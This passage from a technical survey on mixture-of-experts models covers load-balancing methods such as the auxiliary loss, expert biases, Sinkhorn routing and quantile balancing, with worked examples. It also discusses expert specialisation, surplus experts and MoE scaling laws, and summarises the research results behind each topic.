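Here $f_i$ is the usage share of expert $i$ in the current batch, $P_i$ is the average probability that the router gave it, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that a layer with four experts has $f = (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0)$ and $P = (0.6, 0.3, 0.05, 0.05)$. Then

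$$L_{\text{aux}} = 4\,(0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.3 + 0 + 0) = 2.04$$

With uniform use, every $f_i$ and $P_i$ is 0.25 and the loss is 1. (Some papers define $f_i$ as the fraction of tokens instead of assignments, in which case uniform use gives $k$.)

The gradient reaches the router only through $P$. The usage share $f$ is computed by counting top-k choices, and a tiny change in the router's parameters leaves nearly all of those choices unchanged. Its derivative is therefore zero except at the points where a token switches experts, so it acts as a constant during training. The probabilities change smoothly. The derivative of the loss with respect to $P_i$ is $E f_i$, which gives 2.8, 1.2, 0 and 0 in the example, so the loss penalises each expert's probability in proportion to the expert's usage.

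But the router controls scores, and raising one expert's probability lowers the others. If every token in the example had the average probabilities, then raising expert $i$'s score on all tokens would change the loss at the rate

$$E P_i\Big(f_i - \sum_j f_j P_j\Big)$$

The sum is 0.51, so the rates are 0.46 for expert 1, −0.25 for expert 2 and −0.10 for each idle expert. Training lowers the first score and raises the other three. Expert 2 gets the largest increase, even though it already has more than an equal share, because each rate includes the factor $P_i$. The less probability an idle expert has, the less the penalty raises its score.

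The value of the loss can also be misleading. The collapsed router described earlier, with probabilities of 0.28 for expert 1 and 0.24 for each of the others, has an auxiliary loss of only $4 \times 0.28 = 1.12$. The correction is still strong, because the loss rises at a rate of 0.81 as expert 1's score increases.

The strength $\lambda$ is hard to choose. *MoE World Tour*, an unofficial translation of a blog post by Jianlin Su, notes that a small value balances the units poorly and a large one interferes with the main task. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) attributes the harm to cases where the balancing gradient works against specialisation.

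*Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts* (Neitemeier, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids the factor $P_i$ by adding a term proportional to $E f_i - 1$ directly to the gradient of each expert's score, a method called load-error injection. In the example, $E f_i - 1$ is 1.8 for expert 1, 0.2 for expert 2 and −1 for each idle expert, so the idle experts' scores now increase the most.

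### Expert-specific biases

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, dropped the penalty and introduced the kind of correction that Kimi K3's router uses, a number $b_i$ for each expert that affects selection but not the mixing weights. These numbers, called biases, start at zero, and *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) gives the usual update after each training step as

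$$b_i \leftarrow b_i + u\,\operatorname{sign}\left(\frac{1}{E} - f_i\right)$$

An expert's bias rises by a small fixed amount $u$ if the expert receives less than an equal share of the inputs, and falls by $u$ if it receives more. No gradient passes through the bias, but it changes which experts run and therefore which are trained.

The three methods would push the scores in the example in different proportions. The table shows the direction and relative size of each push before any strength setting is applied. Only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

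| Expert | Usage share | Auxiliary loss | Load-error injection | Fixed-step bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | −0.46 | −1.8 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | +0.25 | −0.2 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | +0.10 | +1 | +1 |
| 4 | 0 | +0.10 | +1 | +1 |

The fixed-step bias changes by the same amount however far an expert's load is from an equal share. If the step size $u$ is 0.001 and an idle expert trails an overused one by 0.05 on some token, the gap closes by 0.002 per step, and the router needs 25 steps to change its choice. According to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, small step sizes adapt slowly and large ones make the load oscillate, so developers have to tune the step size by hand. Falke and colleagues found that the step size hardly affected balance within a certain range, but that the method soon stopped working outside it.

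### Balanced assignment, Sinkhorn routing and quantile balancing

Other methods start by requiring that each expert get exactly an equal share of the batch. Suppose four tokens each have to choose one of two experts.

| Token | Original scores | After one Sinkhorn round | With quantile biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.65, 0.35 |
| B | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.57, 0.43 | 0.55, 0.45 |
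| C | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.44, 0.56 | 0.45, 0.55 |
| D | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.33, 0.67 | 0.35, 0.65 |

Ordinary top-1 routing would send all four tokens to expert 1. Balanced assignment gives each expert two tokens and chooses the split with the highest total score. Here, it keeps A and B on expert 1 and moves C and D, whose scores drop least, to expert 2, for a total of 2.4. This guarantees perfect balance but requires the scores of all tokens at once. According to a translated post on Su's blog, kexue.fm, a language model that is generating text doesn't have the later tokens yet. It has to go back to ordinary top-k selection, which differs from the rule it trained with.

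Sinkhorn routing is an approximation that takes less computation. It treats the scores as a table of positive numbers, rescales the columns so that every expert has the same total, then rescales the rows so that each token's total is 1, and repeats. In the example, expert 1's column adds up to 3 and expert 2's to 1, while equal use requires 2 each, so the first round multiplies the columns by 2/3 and 2 before rescaling the rows. After that round, tokens C and D already have higher scores for expert 2. Further rounds bring the column totals closer to 2, but the router then picks the largest entries, so the actual counts may remain slightly uneven.

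Quantile balancing calculates the biases directly. Su proposed it in February 2026, and Kimi K3 uses it. Neitemeier and colleagues describe the method in four steps.

1. For each token $t$, find the cut-off $\tau_t$, which is the $(k+1)$th highest score after adding the current biases.
2. For each expert, compute the margin $\tau_t - s_{t,i}$ on every token. This is the bias that the expert would need to reach the cut-off.
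3. Set the expert's new bias to the $k/E$ quantile of its margins, so that the fraction of tokens on which the bias is large enough is $k/E$, an equal share.
4. Subtract the average bias from all of them, which doesn't affect the selection, and use the results in the next training step.

With zero biases in the four-token example, the cut-off is always expert 2's score. Expert 1's margins are −0.8, −0.6, −0.4 and −0.2, and the midpoint of the middle two is −0.5. Expert 2's margins are all 0. Centring −0.5 and 0 gives biases of −0.25 and +0.25, with which the router makes the same choices as balanced assignment. Neitemeier and colleagues prove that some set of biases always supports the best balanced assignment, apart from the handling of ties. A single update won't always find those biases, because all the experts' biases change at once.

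For Kimi K3, which runs 16 of 896 experts, the target is 1.8% of tokens per expert. Nobody has to choose a step size or a penalty strength. But the tokens of one training step are spread across many processors, and the average of the processors' separate quantiles isn't the quantile of the whole batch. Kimi K3's training combines histograms of the margins from all processors, which gives the quantile to within the width of a histogram bar. Neitemeier and colleagues found a way to compute it exactly. In their models with 7.5 billion parameters, MaxVio, the excess load on the busiest expert, was 0.74 with the exact quantile and 0.92 with averaged quantiles. They trained each version only once, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

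*Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) applies quantile balancing with one set of biases for text and another for images. A balancing rule isn't strictly necessary, since Kirsch and colleagues used expectation-maximisation to train small modular networks without a penalty.

### Over how much text should usage be even?

Developers balance usage because idle experts waste expensive processors and leave parameters poorly trained (Han and Zhong, 2025, *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*). Falke and colleagues point out that these two reasons call for different amounts of balance. To avoid dead experts, each expert needs a reasonable amount of training signal over the whole of training. To keep all processors busy, each expert needs nearly the same number of tokens in every small batch. Many training programs balance usage within the tokens on one processor,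 which are often a single sequence from a single source.

Falke and colleagues at Amazon built their testbed to measure what this does to specialisation. They used equal amounts of Wikipedia text in eight languages: German, Korean, Japanese, Chinese, Hebrew, Thai, Hindi and Arabic. The model had one mixture-of-experts layer with 32 experts, four of which ran for each token. A router could therefore reserve four experts for each language and still use all 32 equally.

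They also needed an example of good routing for comparison. Digits, punctuation and some names appear in every language, so they trained a classifier to guess the language from a single token, which it did correctly 79% of the time. Their reference router sent half of the tokens, those the classifier had guessed correctly with the most confidence, to the four experts for their language. The model learned where to send the rest. This gave a lower loss on held-out text than every learned router they tried. Sending every token to its language's experts gave the worst result.

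They then trained models with 270 million total parameters in 98 configurations, each on about 10.5 billion tokens. The configurations differed in the balancing method (auxiliary loss, expert bias, Sinkhorn routing or balanced assignment), its strength where this was adjustable, and its scope, which is the number of sequences over which the method balances usage (1, 2, 8, 16 or 64).

Scope mattered much more than method. With a scope of one sequence, weakening the auxiliary loss increased specialization but reduced utilization by a similar amount. Larger scopes allowed more of both, and the models that did well on both also tended to have lower loss. All four methods worked well at a large enough scope. Balanced assignment had the highest utilization, as expected, but the methods otherwise differed little. Earlier claims that expert biases beat the auxiliary loss were based on comparisons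 at different scopes.

Each sequence contained 8,192 tokens in one language. If usage has to be even within each sequence, the router must spread every language over all 32 experts, so no expert can specialise by language. A batch of 64 sequences contains about eight in each language, so the router can assign each language its own experts and still use all the experts evenly across the batch.

The larger check used models with 9.6 billion parameters, 35 times as many, and 2 trillion tokens of ordinary training data. These are the models mentioned earlier that had equal utilization but unequal loss. They differed in scope, which was 4, 16 or 64 sequences. Loss fell as scope grew, especially on specialised text such as mathematics and scientific papers. All of the larger models used the auxiliary loss, so this check supports the finding about scope but doesn't test the finding that the method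 hardly matters. The small-scale results also come from favourable data, in which the domains are equally common and easy to tell apart. When Falke and colleagues trained the same 98 small configurations on ordinary data, the combined score for utilization and specialisation on the testbed was only weakly related to loss (rank correlation −0.28, against −0.80 on the eight languages).

Some systems limit the number of tokens per expert and skip the routed experts for any tokens above the limit. This cancels the benefit of balancing over a large scope. Under strict limits, the best models in the testbed were those balanced strongly over few sequences, because the others skipped the experts for too many tokens. The experiments of Neitemeier and colleagues also suggest that local balancing can make predictions worse. After 100 billion tokens, the version that balanced only the whole batch had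 a lower average prediction error (0.657 bits per byte) than all four versions with an added local term (0.672 to 0.685). But after 500 billion tokens, in the one comparison they continued, accuracy was slightly higher with the local term.

Developers can also leave the routing unchanged and even out the work across processors. *Grouped Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how Kimi K3's software does this during training by copying experts between processors. The router can then send many tokens to one expert without making the other processors wait.

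### What even usage says about the data

If a trained model uses its experts equally, that may reflect the balancing rule rather than the needs of the data. Most large models are trained with one of these balancing methods, and a router can meet an equal-use target whether or not the data divides into equal parts. For example, on the mix of 90% prose and 10% code, router A used each prose expert nine times as much as each code expert. Strict balancing would send prose to the code experts until all the experts were used equally. An analyst who saw only the final shares could not tell that the domains differed in size.

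Experts can still specialise when their usage is balanced. Rokah, Veress and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-of-Experts Models in Vision*, trained an image classifier with eight experts on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes. A balancing penalty and noise kept average usage even, but most experts still handled mainly one or two classes.

Balancing can also create differences between domains. *Relax Within, Balance Across* (2026) shows that a balancing penalty on mixed data can make total usage uniform while images and text are each distributed unevenly. Suppose that a quarter of the tokens come from images, and that four experts receive shares of 0.55, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05 of them. Total usage is even only if the text shares are about 0.15, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32. Because images take up most of expert 1's quota, text uses that expert least, which may have nothing to do with how well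 it handles text.

*Lit Up but Not Needed* (2026) tested the effect of balancing in Kimi-VL, an image and text model that selects experts with the help of learned biases. With the biases in place, 144 experts counted as exclusive to images. Setting the biases to zero in the trained model reduced this to 53, of which 40 were in the original set. The share of image routing that went to the eight experts per layer most used for images rose from 27% to 54%. The model's behaviour barely changed, so most of the apparently image-specific experts counted as such because of the balancing rule. But all the experts had trained with the biases in place, so the test can't show which ones would have specialised in images without them.

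Uneven shares are no easier to interpret. Zhang trained the same classifier, which had 16 experts in four groups of four, on the same images three times, changing only the random starting point. Accuracy was about 47.5% each time. The busiest group received 45% of the routing in one run, 46% in another and 35% in the third, and it was not the same group in all three runs.

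## When a task has separate parts, does a modular network find them?

Zhang's three runs divided the same images differently, and nothing in the data showed which division was right. Researchers can check a division only if they know the structure of the task, usually because they designed the task. For example, if they generate data from two formulas, they can check whether a network with two units uses a different unit for each formula.

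### Treating the choice of unit as a hidden variable

Kirsch and colleagues described routing in terms of probabilities. Each input $x$ has a known correct output $y$ and an unobserved choice of units $a$. The router gives each choice a probability $p(a \mid x)$, and the chosen units give the correct output a probability $p(y \mid x, a)$. The network's overall probability for the correct output is a sum over all choices:

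$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_a p(a \mid x)\,p(y \mid x, a)$$

Training should raise this probability, but the sum usually has too many terms to compute. Their image classifier chose two of ten units at each of five layers, which gives $10^{10}$ choices per image. They therefore used a form of expectation-maximisation, a standard method for models with hidden variables, and stored one best guess at the choice of units for each training example.

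1. Assign every example a random choice of units.
2. For a batch of examples, draw some alternative choices from the router (ten in the language experiments). If an alternative has a higher value of $p(a \mid x)\,p(y \mid x, a)$ than the stored choice, store it instead. This is the expectation step.
3. Take several gradient steps using the stored choices (15 in the language experiments). The units improve on the examples assigned to them, and the router learns to predict the assignments. This is the maximisation step.
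4. Go back to step 2.

Suppose the stored choice for an example is unit 1. The router gives it a probability of 0.6, but the unit gives the correct output a probability of only 0.2, so the product is 0.12. If the router also draws unit 2, whose corresponding probabilities are 0.3 and 0.9, the product is higher, at 0.27, and the example moves to unit 2. Top-1 routing would have run only unit 1, so it could not have compared the two. But a unit that the router almost never draws is still rarely tried. Kirsch and colleagues found that they also had to take enough gradient steps between reassignments to avoid collapse.

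Their simplest test used inputs from two equally common clusters of points. The correct output was a rotated copy of the input for one cluster and a copy with each coordinate rescaled for the other. The network had two units and ran one per input. The loss fell to nearly zero, and so did $H_a$, the router's average uncertainty about a single input. $H_b$, the entropy of its average choice, settled near the maximum of 1 bit. One unit had learned the rotation and the other the rescaling, and the router picked the right unit for each point. This was an easy case, because there was exactly one unit for each transformation and a point's position indicated which transformation applied.

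They then trained small recurrent language models, with only eight neurons in each unit, on the Penn Treebank, a dataset of 0.9 million words. The table gives the perplexity on test text after 50,000 steps. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per word, so lower is better. REINFORCE is a reinforcement-learning method that tries choices at random and makes the successful ones more likely.

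| Units available | Units run per word | Expectation-maximisation | REINFORCE | No routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 | 229.7 | 240.8 | |
| 5 | 1 | 236.8 | 240.5 | |
| 15 | 3 | 246.5 | 274.1 | |
| 5 | 3 | 236.3 | 267.6 | |
| 3 | 3 | | | 241.3 |
| 1 | 1 | | | 247.4 |

Choosing one unit from 15 worked better than using three fixed units, which takes about three times the computation, but choosing three from 15 worked worse. Kirsch and colleagues say only that choosing three seems harder to learn. One possible reason is that the number of choices per word rises from 15 to 3,375, while the method still draws only ten alternatives. Some of the 15 units had recognisable roles, such as handling numerals or the beginnings of sentences. But nobody knows the correct way to divide English into 15 parts, so these roles can't be checked against a known answer.

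On CIFAR-10, routing raised accuracy on the training images but not on new ones. The router had overfitted to specific features of the training images, and a more constrained router overfitted considerably less. A network can therefore find a division that helps only on its training data.

### Thousands of networks and a known set of rules

Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, made the router's job easier by including the answer in the input. Each example in their simplest task has two random numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a label $c$ that names one of $R$ equally common rules. Each rule is a different weighted sum:

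$$y = \alpha_c x_1 + \beta_c x_2$$

If rule 1 is $2x_1 - x_2$ and rule 2 is $x_1 + 3x_2$, the inputs 1 and 2 give 0 under the first rule and 7 under the second. Other versions used attention layers or recurrent networks, with rules to suit them. The researchers compared four types of model with roughly equal numbers of parameters:

- A monolithic model is one network that processes the numbers and the label together.
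- A modular model has $R$ units. Each unit produces an answer and a score from the numbers and the label, and the scores determine how much each answer counts.
- A "modular-op" model is the same, except that the scores depend only on the label.
- An oracle model uses the label to pick the unit, so each rule has its own unit from the start.

With enough capacity, each type of model in the list can represent everything that the types below it can. For instance, a modular-op router can behave like the oracle by copying the label. If it does worse than the oracle, the cause is its training rather than a limit on what the network can compute.

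Mittal and colleagues trained about 20,000 models, with 2 to 32 rules and five model sizes. For each setting they drew five sets of rules and trained from five random starting points. The oracle performed best most often and learned faster. Its advantage was largest with many rules. With few rules, monolithic models did about as well as the others and sometimes better. Models with learned routers generally beat monolithic ones, but often only by a small margin. Specialisation also helped on test data with more widely spread numbers or different sequence lengths. These changes were mild, though, and the results often closely followed those on ordinary test data.

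The learned routers collapsed, and the collapse got worse as the number of rules grew. Modular-op models collapsed less than modular ones, so the collapse happened partly because the numbers interfered with the router's use of the label. As a control, the researchers activated units at random, which produced no collapse but very poor specialisation, like router B in the earlier example.

Each network had exactly as many units as rules, so no unit was surplus. Mittal and colleagues show one network in which one unit never activates and another unit handles two rules. The oracle would have given the idle unit a rule of its own, so an unused unit here is a sign that training failed. This failure does not necessarily hurt performance when there are few rules, because a single network can handle several.

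These experiments also favoured the networks by using new examples at every training step, so they could not overfit as Kirsch and colleagues' router did on images. But the researchers used no load balancing and did not tune the training settings, which put learned routing at a disadvantage. Every unit ran on every input, so the results don't show how much a top-k router would collapse.

Whether a network finds the separate parts of a task may depend heavily on how much data it has. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) studied networks without a router, in which a training penalty encourages separate pathways for separate parts of a task. The number of examples needed before the pathways separated grew exponentially with the number of parts. A learner that knew the structure in advance would need far fewer examples, because it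 could treat each part as a small problem of its own.

An oracle can also help on real text, as the partly hand-specified router of Falke and colleagues did in the eight-language experiments.

### When is it worth specialising?

Networks may fail to divide a task because they can solve it without doing so. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, tested this with pairs of recurrent sub-networks of 25 neurons each and no router. Each sub-network received one handwritten digit and had to recognise it. It needed only one fact from the other sub-network, which was whether the other digit was odd or even.

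The researchers varied the number of connections between the two sub-networks. Even when only about a tenth of the possible connections were in place, the two were only weakly specialised. Specialisation rose sharply only when almost all the connections were gone.

In another version, both sub-networks saw both digits. This is closer to a routed network, where any unit can process any input. Here the size of the sub-networks mattered most, and they specialised when each had too few neurons to recognise both digits. Strong correlation between the two digits prevented specialisation, because knowing one digit revealed a lot about the other. These findings fit those of Mittal and colleagues, who found that specialisation brought little benefit when there were few rules to learn.

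Mittal and colleagues concluded that learned routers need extra help to specialise. One form of help is a better starting point, and *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* (2024) describes a learning rule that sets, before the main training, which input features each unit responds to. On an artificial regression task, the units ended up close to the true parts, and the method performed nearly as well as one that started from the true parts. On a task with several pictures in each input, each unit became sensitive to a single picture.

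### More experts than the task needs

Suppose a task has four rules. If a network with four units leaves one idle, some other unit must cover more than one rule, but if a network with six units leaves two idle, each rule can still have its own unit. Usage shares can't distinguish these cases unless the number of rules is known, and nobody knows how many parts a large language model's task has.

Even when the number of tasks is known, there may not be one expert per task. *Routing in Gradient Space* (2026) uses mixtures of five to eight known tasks and a layer that runs four of its eight experts. If each of five tasks always used a fixed set of four experts, there would be 20 pairings of task and expert, so each expert would serve 2.5 tasks on average. This is a good reason for the paper to measure which tasks an expert's training signal comes from, as well as how often the expert runs.

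Surplus experts can also be used. Do, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Dendrograms of Mixing Measures for Softmax-Gated Gaussian Mixture of Experts*, studied statistical models that have more experts than the process that generated the data, and in which every expert contributes to every prediction. Several fitted experts can end up close to the same true expert and divide its share between them. If that share is 0.3, two copies might have shares of 0.2 and 0.1, and neither would look unused. *Model Selection for Gaussian-gated Gaussian Mixture of Experts Using Dendrograms* (2025) describes the same problem with a different router, and *Fast Model Selection and Stable Optimization for Softmax-Gated Multinomial-Logistic Mixture of Experts* (2026) describes it for classification.

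Such copies barely harm the predictions but make the individual experts hard to estimate. Ignoring logarithms, the error in the predicted distribution shrinks as $N^{-1/2}$, where $N$ is the number of examples. When two fitted experts share one true expert, the guaranteed rate is only $N^{-1/4}$ for the experts' slopes and $N^{-1/8}$ for their intercepts and the router's weights. Halving an error takes 4 times as much data at the first rate, 16 times at the second and 256 times at the third. Do and colleagues merge the most similar experts step by step, which restores the $N^{-1/2}$ rate. In simulations, the sequence of merges also revealed the true number of experts.

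### A theorem on surplus experts

Liao and Kyrillidis (2025), in *Guided by the Experts*, proved that under certain conditions the surplus experts don't become copies. A "teacher" network with $m^*$ experts generates the correct outputs, and a "student" network with a larger number of experts, $m$, learns from them. Both have the form

$$f(x) = \sum_i \pi(v_i \cdot x)\,\sigma(w_i \cdot x), \qquad \sigma(a) = a^3 - 3a$$

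The vector $v_i$ belongs to the router and $w_i$ to the expert, and both are rescaled to length 1. The function $\pi$ turns each expert's score into a weight between 0 and 1, separately for each expert. All experts run on every input (soft routing), so the routing doesn't reduce computation.

- The inputs are vectors of $d$ independent, normally distributed numbers with mean 0 and variance 1.
- The teacher's vectors are all at right angles to one another, and its experts are equally important.
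- The student has at least a constant times $m^* \log(m^*/\delta)$ experts, where a smaller $\delta$ means a smaller chance that the result fails.
- The input length $d$ is very large compared with $m$.
- Training follows the exact gradient of the average loss over all possible inputs, in infinitely small steps.

Under these assumptions, training very probably reaches a stage at which each teacher expert has exactly one student expert that nearly coincides with it. The time this takes grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$. The other student experts remain almost at right angles to the teacher's experts and to one another. In a simulation with five teacher experts, 25 student experts and $d = 1{,}000$, only five student experts matched a teacher expert.

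Small differences at the start decide which experts succeed. Let $\gamma$ be the cosine of the angle between a student expert's vector and a teacher expert's vector. Early in training, and up to a constant factor,

$$\frac{d\gamma}{dt} = \gamma^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \gamma(t) = \frac{1}{1/\gamma(0) - t}$$

If two student experts start at 0.005 and 0.004, the first reaches 0.5 at $t = 198$, when the second is still at 0.019. The router's vector turns towards the teacher's at a rate proportional to $\gamma^3$, so the router makes little progress until the expert has learned something.

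Liao and Kyrillidis then prune the student. At each step they remove the expert whose removal gives the lowest loss, and they stop when no further removal would lower it. They prove that this removes all the surplus experts and keeps every expert that matches the teacher. A surplus expert only adds error, because its output is almost unrelated to the correct answer, and training cannot turn it off because its vectors have a fixed length. Further training of the remaining experts then brings the loss to zero.

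The timing of the pruning matters because the student learns the teacher's experts one after another. Partway through training, a student expert that hasn't yet matched a teacher expert looks much like a surplus one, so pruning would probably remove it. The guarantee begins to apply once the student has learned the last teacher expert, and lasts for a period that grows with $\sqrt{d}$.

In this theorem, an "unused" expert is one that matches no teacher expert. These experts are surplus, but the router still gives them weight. Given the router's design and the assumed inputs, every expert has an average routing weight of exactly 0.5, whether or not it matches a teacher expert. A usage count therefore could not have found the surplus experts. The pruning method finds them by measuring the loss.

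Language models are far from meeting the theorem's conditions. The proof assumes that all the experts run and that $d$ is larger than a multiple of $m^4$. For 384 experts, $m^4$ is about 22 billion, while Motif 3's token vectors have length 4,096. The condition on $d$ may be stricter than necessary, since in the simulation $m^4$ was 390,625 and $d$ was only 1,000.

### Task routing and the recovery of individual experts

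Nandakumar, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers*, considered tasks that look more like language. Each task has a set of sentence templates, such as "X is in Y", and a table of pairs to fill them, such as Paris and France. The researchers proved that a single-layer transformer with one expert per task can send each sentence to the right expert and predict valid next words with as little error as desired. The attention layer separates the template from the subject, the router uses only the template, and the expert looks up the fact.

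The size of an expert depends only on its own task, however many other tasks the network handles. If the task has $T$ templates of at most $L$ tokens and fewer than $N$ pairs, its expert needs at most $LT + N$ neurons. For example, a task with five templates of ten tokens and about 200 pairs would need at most about 250 neurons. Every expert in this construction has a task, so an expert goes unused only when the sample contains no sentences from its task.

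The proof shows that such a network exists, but not that training would produce it. Nandakumar and colleagues also trained single-layer models on facts from a public knowledge base. When they trained on next-word prediction alone, or added a load-balancing penalty, routing was diffuse, with no clear link between tasks and experts. The link became clear only when they trained the router on the task labels. Accuracy was similar under all three methods, though task labels did slightly better when there were more experts. These networks could therefore learn the facts without dividing them by task.

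Accurate predictions don't guarantee accurate experts, because two experts with similar outputs can exchange some of their work without changing the total. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparse Routing Help?*, calculated how much this matters. Let $k$ be the number of experts, $n$ the number of examples, and $\Delta$ the average difference between the outputs of the two most similar experts. The error in the predicted distribution shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{\log n / n}$, however small $\Delta$ is. If all the experts run on every input, the bound on the error of the individual experts is proportional to

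$$\Delta^{-(2k-2)}\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{n}}$$

With four experts, halving $\Delta$ multiplies this bound by 64. If the router runs only $K \geq 2$ experts per input, $K$ replaces $k$ in the exponent. With two of the four experts running, halving $\Delta$ multiplies the bound by 4. With one expert running, the bound doesn't depend on $\Delta$, because each output comes from a single expert and there are no combined outputs to separate.

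This is a limited point in favour of sparse routing. The bounds are upper limits, so the true errors may depend less on $\Delta$. The results for sparse routing also cover each expert only on the inputs for which it runs, and they don't ensure that an analyst can link what an expert does on one kind of input with what it does on another. Nguyen and colleagues assume that the number of experts is known, which rules out surplus ones. In their setting, a rarely selected expert is a real part of the process that generated the data, but there are few examples from which to learn what it does.

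## Does adding experts lower the loss when compute is fixed?

Nobody knows how many parts a language model's task has, so researchers train models with different numbers of experts and compare the loss. If the number of active parameters and the training text stay the same, adding experts lowers the loss over most of the range tested. The answer is less simple when memory or hardware time is limited.

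A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts the loss from quantities known before training. For dense models the usual form is

$$L = \frac{a}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{D^{\beta}} + L_0$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and the other symbols are fitted constants. The first term shrinks as the model grows and the second as the training text grows. $L_0$ is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text. Training a dense model takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations. For a mixture of experts, the active parameters $N_a$ take the place of $N$, so the training compute is about

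$$C = 6 N_a D$$

and adding experts barely changes it. "Fixed compute" still leaves several possibilities open:

- If active parameters and training tokens are both fixed, extra experts only add stored parameters.
- If only $C$ is fixed, a designer can also shrink the active part of the model and train it on more tokens.
- If $C$ and the total $N$ are fixed, as when memory is limited, a sparser model has fewer active parameters and trains on more tokens.
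- If hardware time is fixed, a design that uses the processors inefficiently gets less training.

### The 2022 law

Clark and colleagues published a scaling law for routed language models in 2022. Apart from an adjustment for very small and very large numbers of experts, it is

$$\log L = a \log B + b \log E + c \log B \log E + d$$

where $B$ is the size of the dense model to which the experts are added and $E$ is the number of experts per layer. The effect of $\log E$ is $b + c \log B$. The fitted $b$ was negative and $c$ positive, so adding experts helped, but it helped less in larger models.

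According to *Parameters vs FLOPs*, a 2024 study disputed this conclusion. The 2022 experiments had trained every model on the same number of tokens and kept expert size constant, and the 2024 study found that these choices partly explained the shrinking benefit. When it varied both, mixtures of experts could outperform dense models at any compute budget.

### A law with a term for sparsity

*Parameters vs FLOPs*, from researchers at Apple, replaces the number of experts with the sparsity $S$, which here means the share of experts that don't run:

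$$L = \frac{a}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{D^{\beta}} + L_0 + \frac{c}{(1-S)^{\lambda}} + \frac{d}{N^{\gamma}(1-S)^{\delta}}$$

The first three terms are the formula for dense models, and the last two are new.

- The capacity term, $a/N^\alpha$, falls as total parameters increase, whether or not they are active.
- The data term, $b/D^\beta$, falls as the model trains on more tokens.
- The sparsity term, $c/(1-S)^\lambda$, depends only on the share of experts that run.
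- The interaction term lets the effect of sparsity depend on the size of the model. The fitted $\delta$ and $\gamma$ are both about 0.16, so the denominator is roughly $[(1-S)N]^{0.16}$. Since $(1-S)N$ approximates the number of active parameters, this term penalises models that have few of them.

One study trained models with between 0 and 98% of their experts inactive, using budgets from $3 \times 10^{19}$ to $10^{21}$ operations. With only compute fixed, the loss fell as the share of inactive experts rose, at every budget. The best models had more total parameters but fewer active ones, which left compute for more training tokens.

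The result was different when total size was also fixed. The best sparsity was then higher for larger models and approached 100%. High sparsity leaves a small model with too few active parameters, and below about 500 million total parameters a dense model was best at most budgets. In a large model, high sparsity reduces the compute per token, so the model can train on enough text to use its capacity. The paper reports in its results that a larger compute budget lowers the best sparsity for a given total size, but states the opposite in its discussion.

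The formula was also less reliable for the sparsest models. It explained 99% of the variation in loss among the runs used to fit it, but only 68% among the runs at 98% sparsity, which the researchers had held back as a test.

Ludziejewski and colleagues (2025) considered memory directly. Their law predicts loss from the number of active parameters, tokens and experts. As *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* describes it, adding experts lowers the loss at a fixed amount of arithmetic per token but uses more memory. The available memory therefore determines the best practical number of experts, which may be smaller than the number that minimises the loss. Ludziejewski and colleagues also argue that a mixture of experts can make better use of memory than a dense model. This is plausible because a mixture needs less arithmetic per token than a dense model of the same total size, so the same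 compute can train it on more tokens.

### A worked example

*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, a 2026 study from Amazon, fitted a similar law to about 150 models trained from scratch on 2.9 to 56 billion tokens of English web text. The models had 104 million to 2.7 billion active parameters, up to 79 billion total parameters, and 8 to 512 experts per layer. Their sparsity, counted by parameters, ranged from 50% to 98.1%.

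The law includes one more variable, the split factor $G$. This is the width of an ordinary dense feed-forward layer divided by the width of one expert, so a larger $G$ means smaller experts. With the fitted coefficients, the law is

$$L = \frac{8.462}{N^{0.1048}} + \frac{88.32}{D^{0.2070}} + \frac{0.1828}{(1-S)^{0.1249}} + \frac{0.7123}{(1-S)^{0.5567} N^{0.1702} G^{0.9513}} + 0.3129$$

For example, two models with 1 billion active parameters and $G = 4$, each trained on 20 billion tokens, would each need about $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ operations. One has 2 billion total parameters and is 50% sparse, while the other has 20 billion and is 95% sparse.

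| Term | 2 billion total | 20 billion total |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Data | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Sparsity | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Interaction | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Constant | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Predicted loss | 2.07 | 1.95 |

Storing ten times as many parameters lowers the capacity term by about 0.20, but the two terms that penalise sparsity add back about 0.08. The loss therefore falls by 0.12, which is equivalent to raising the geometric mean probability of the correct next token by about 12%. In this example, the formula predicts that the loss would start to rise again at a sparsity of about 99.4%. No run was that sparse, and the paper notes that the rise near 100% comes from the form of the equation rather than from measurements.

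The law predicts the total loss more reliably than it divides that loss into individual terms. The typical error was only 0.008 on the models with the most active parameters, which the researchers left out of the fit. But many different sets of coefficients fit the runs almost equally well, and the data determine only the exponents of $D$ and $G$ individually. For example, the sparsity term rises with sparsity in Amazon's fit but falls in the Apple fit, where $\lambda$ is −0.17. Both laws still predict a lower loss for the sparser model in the example.

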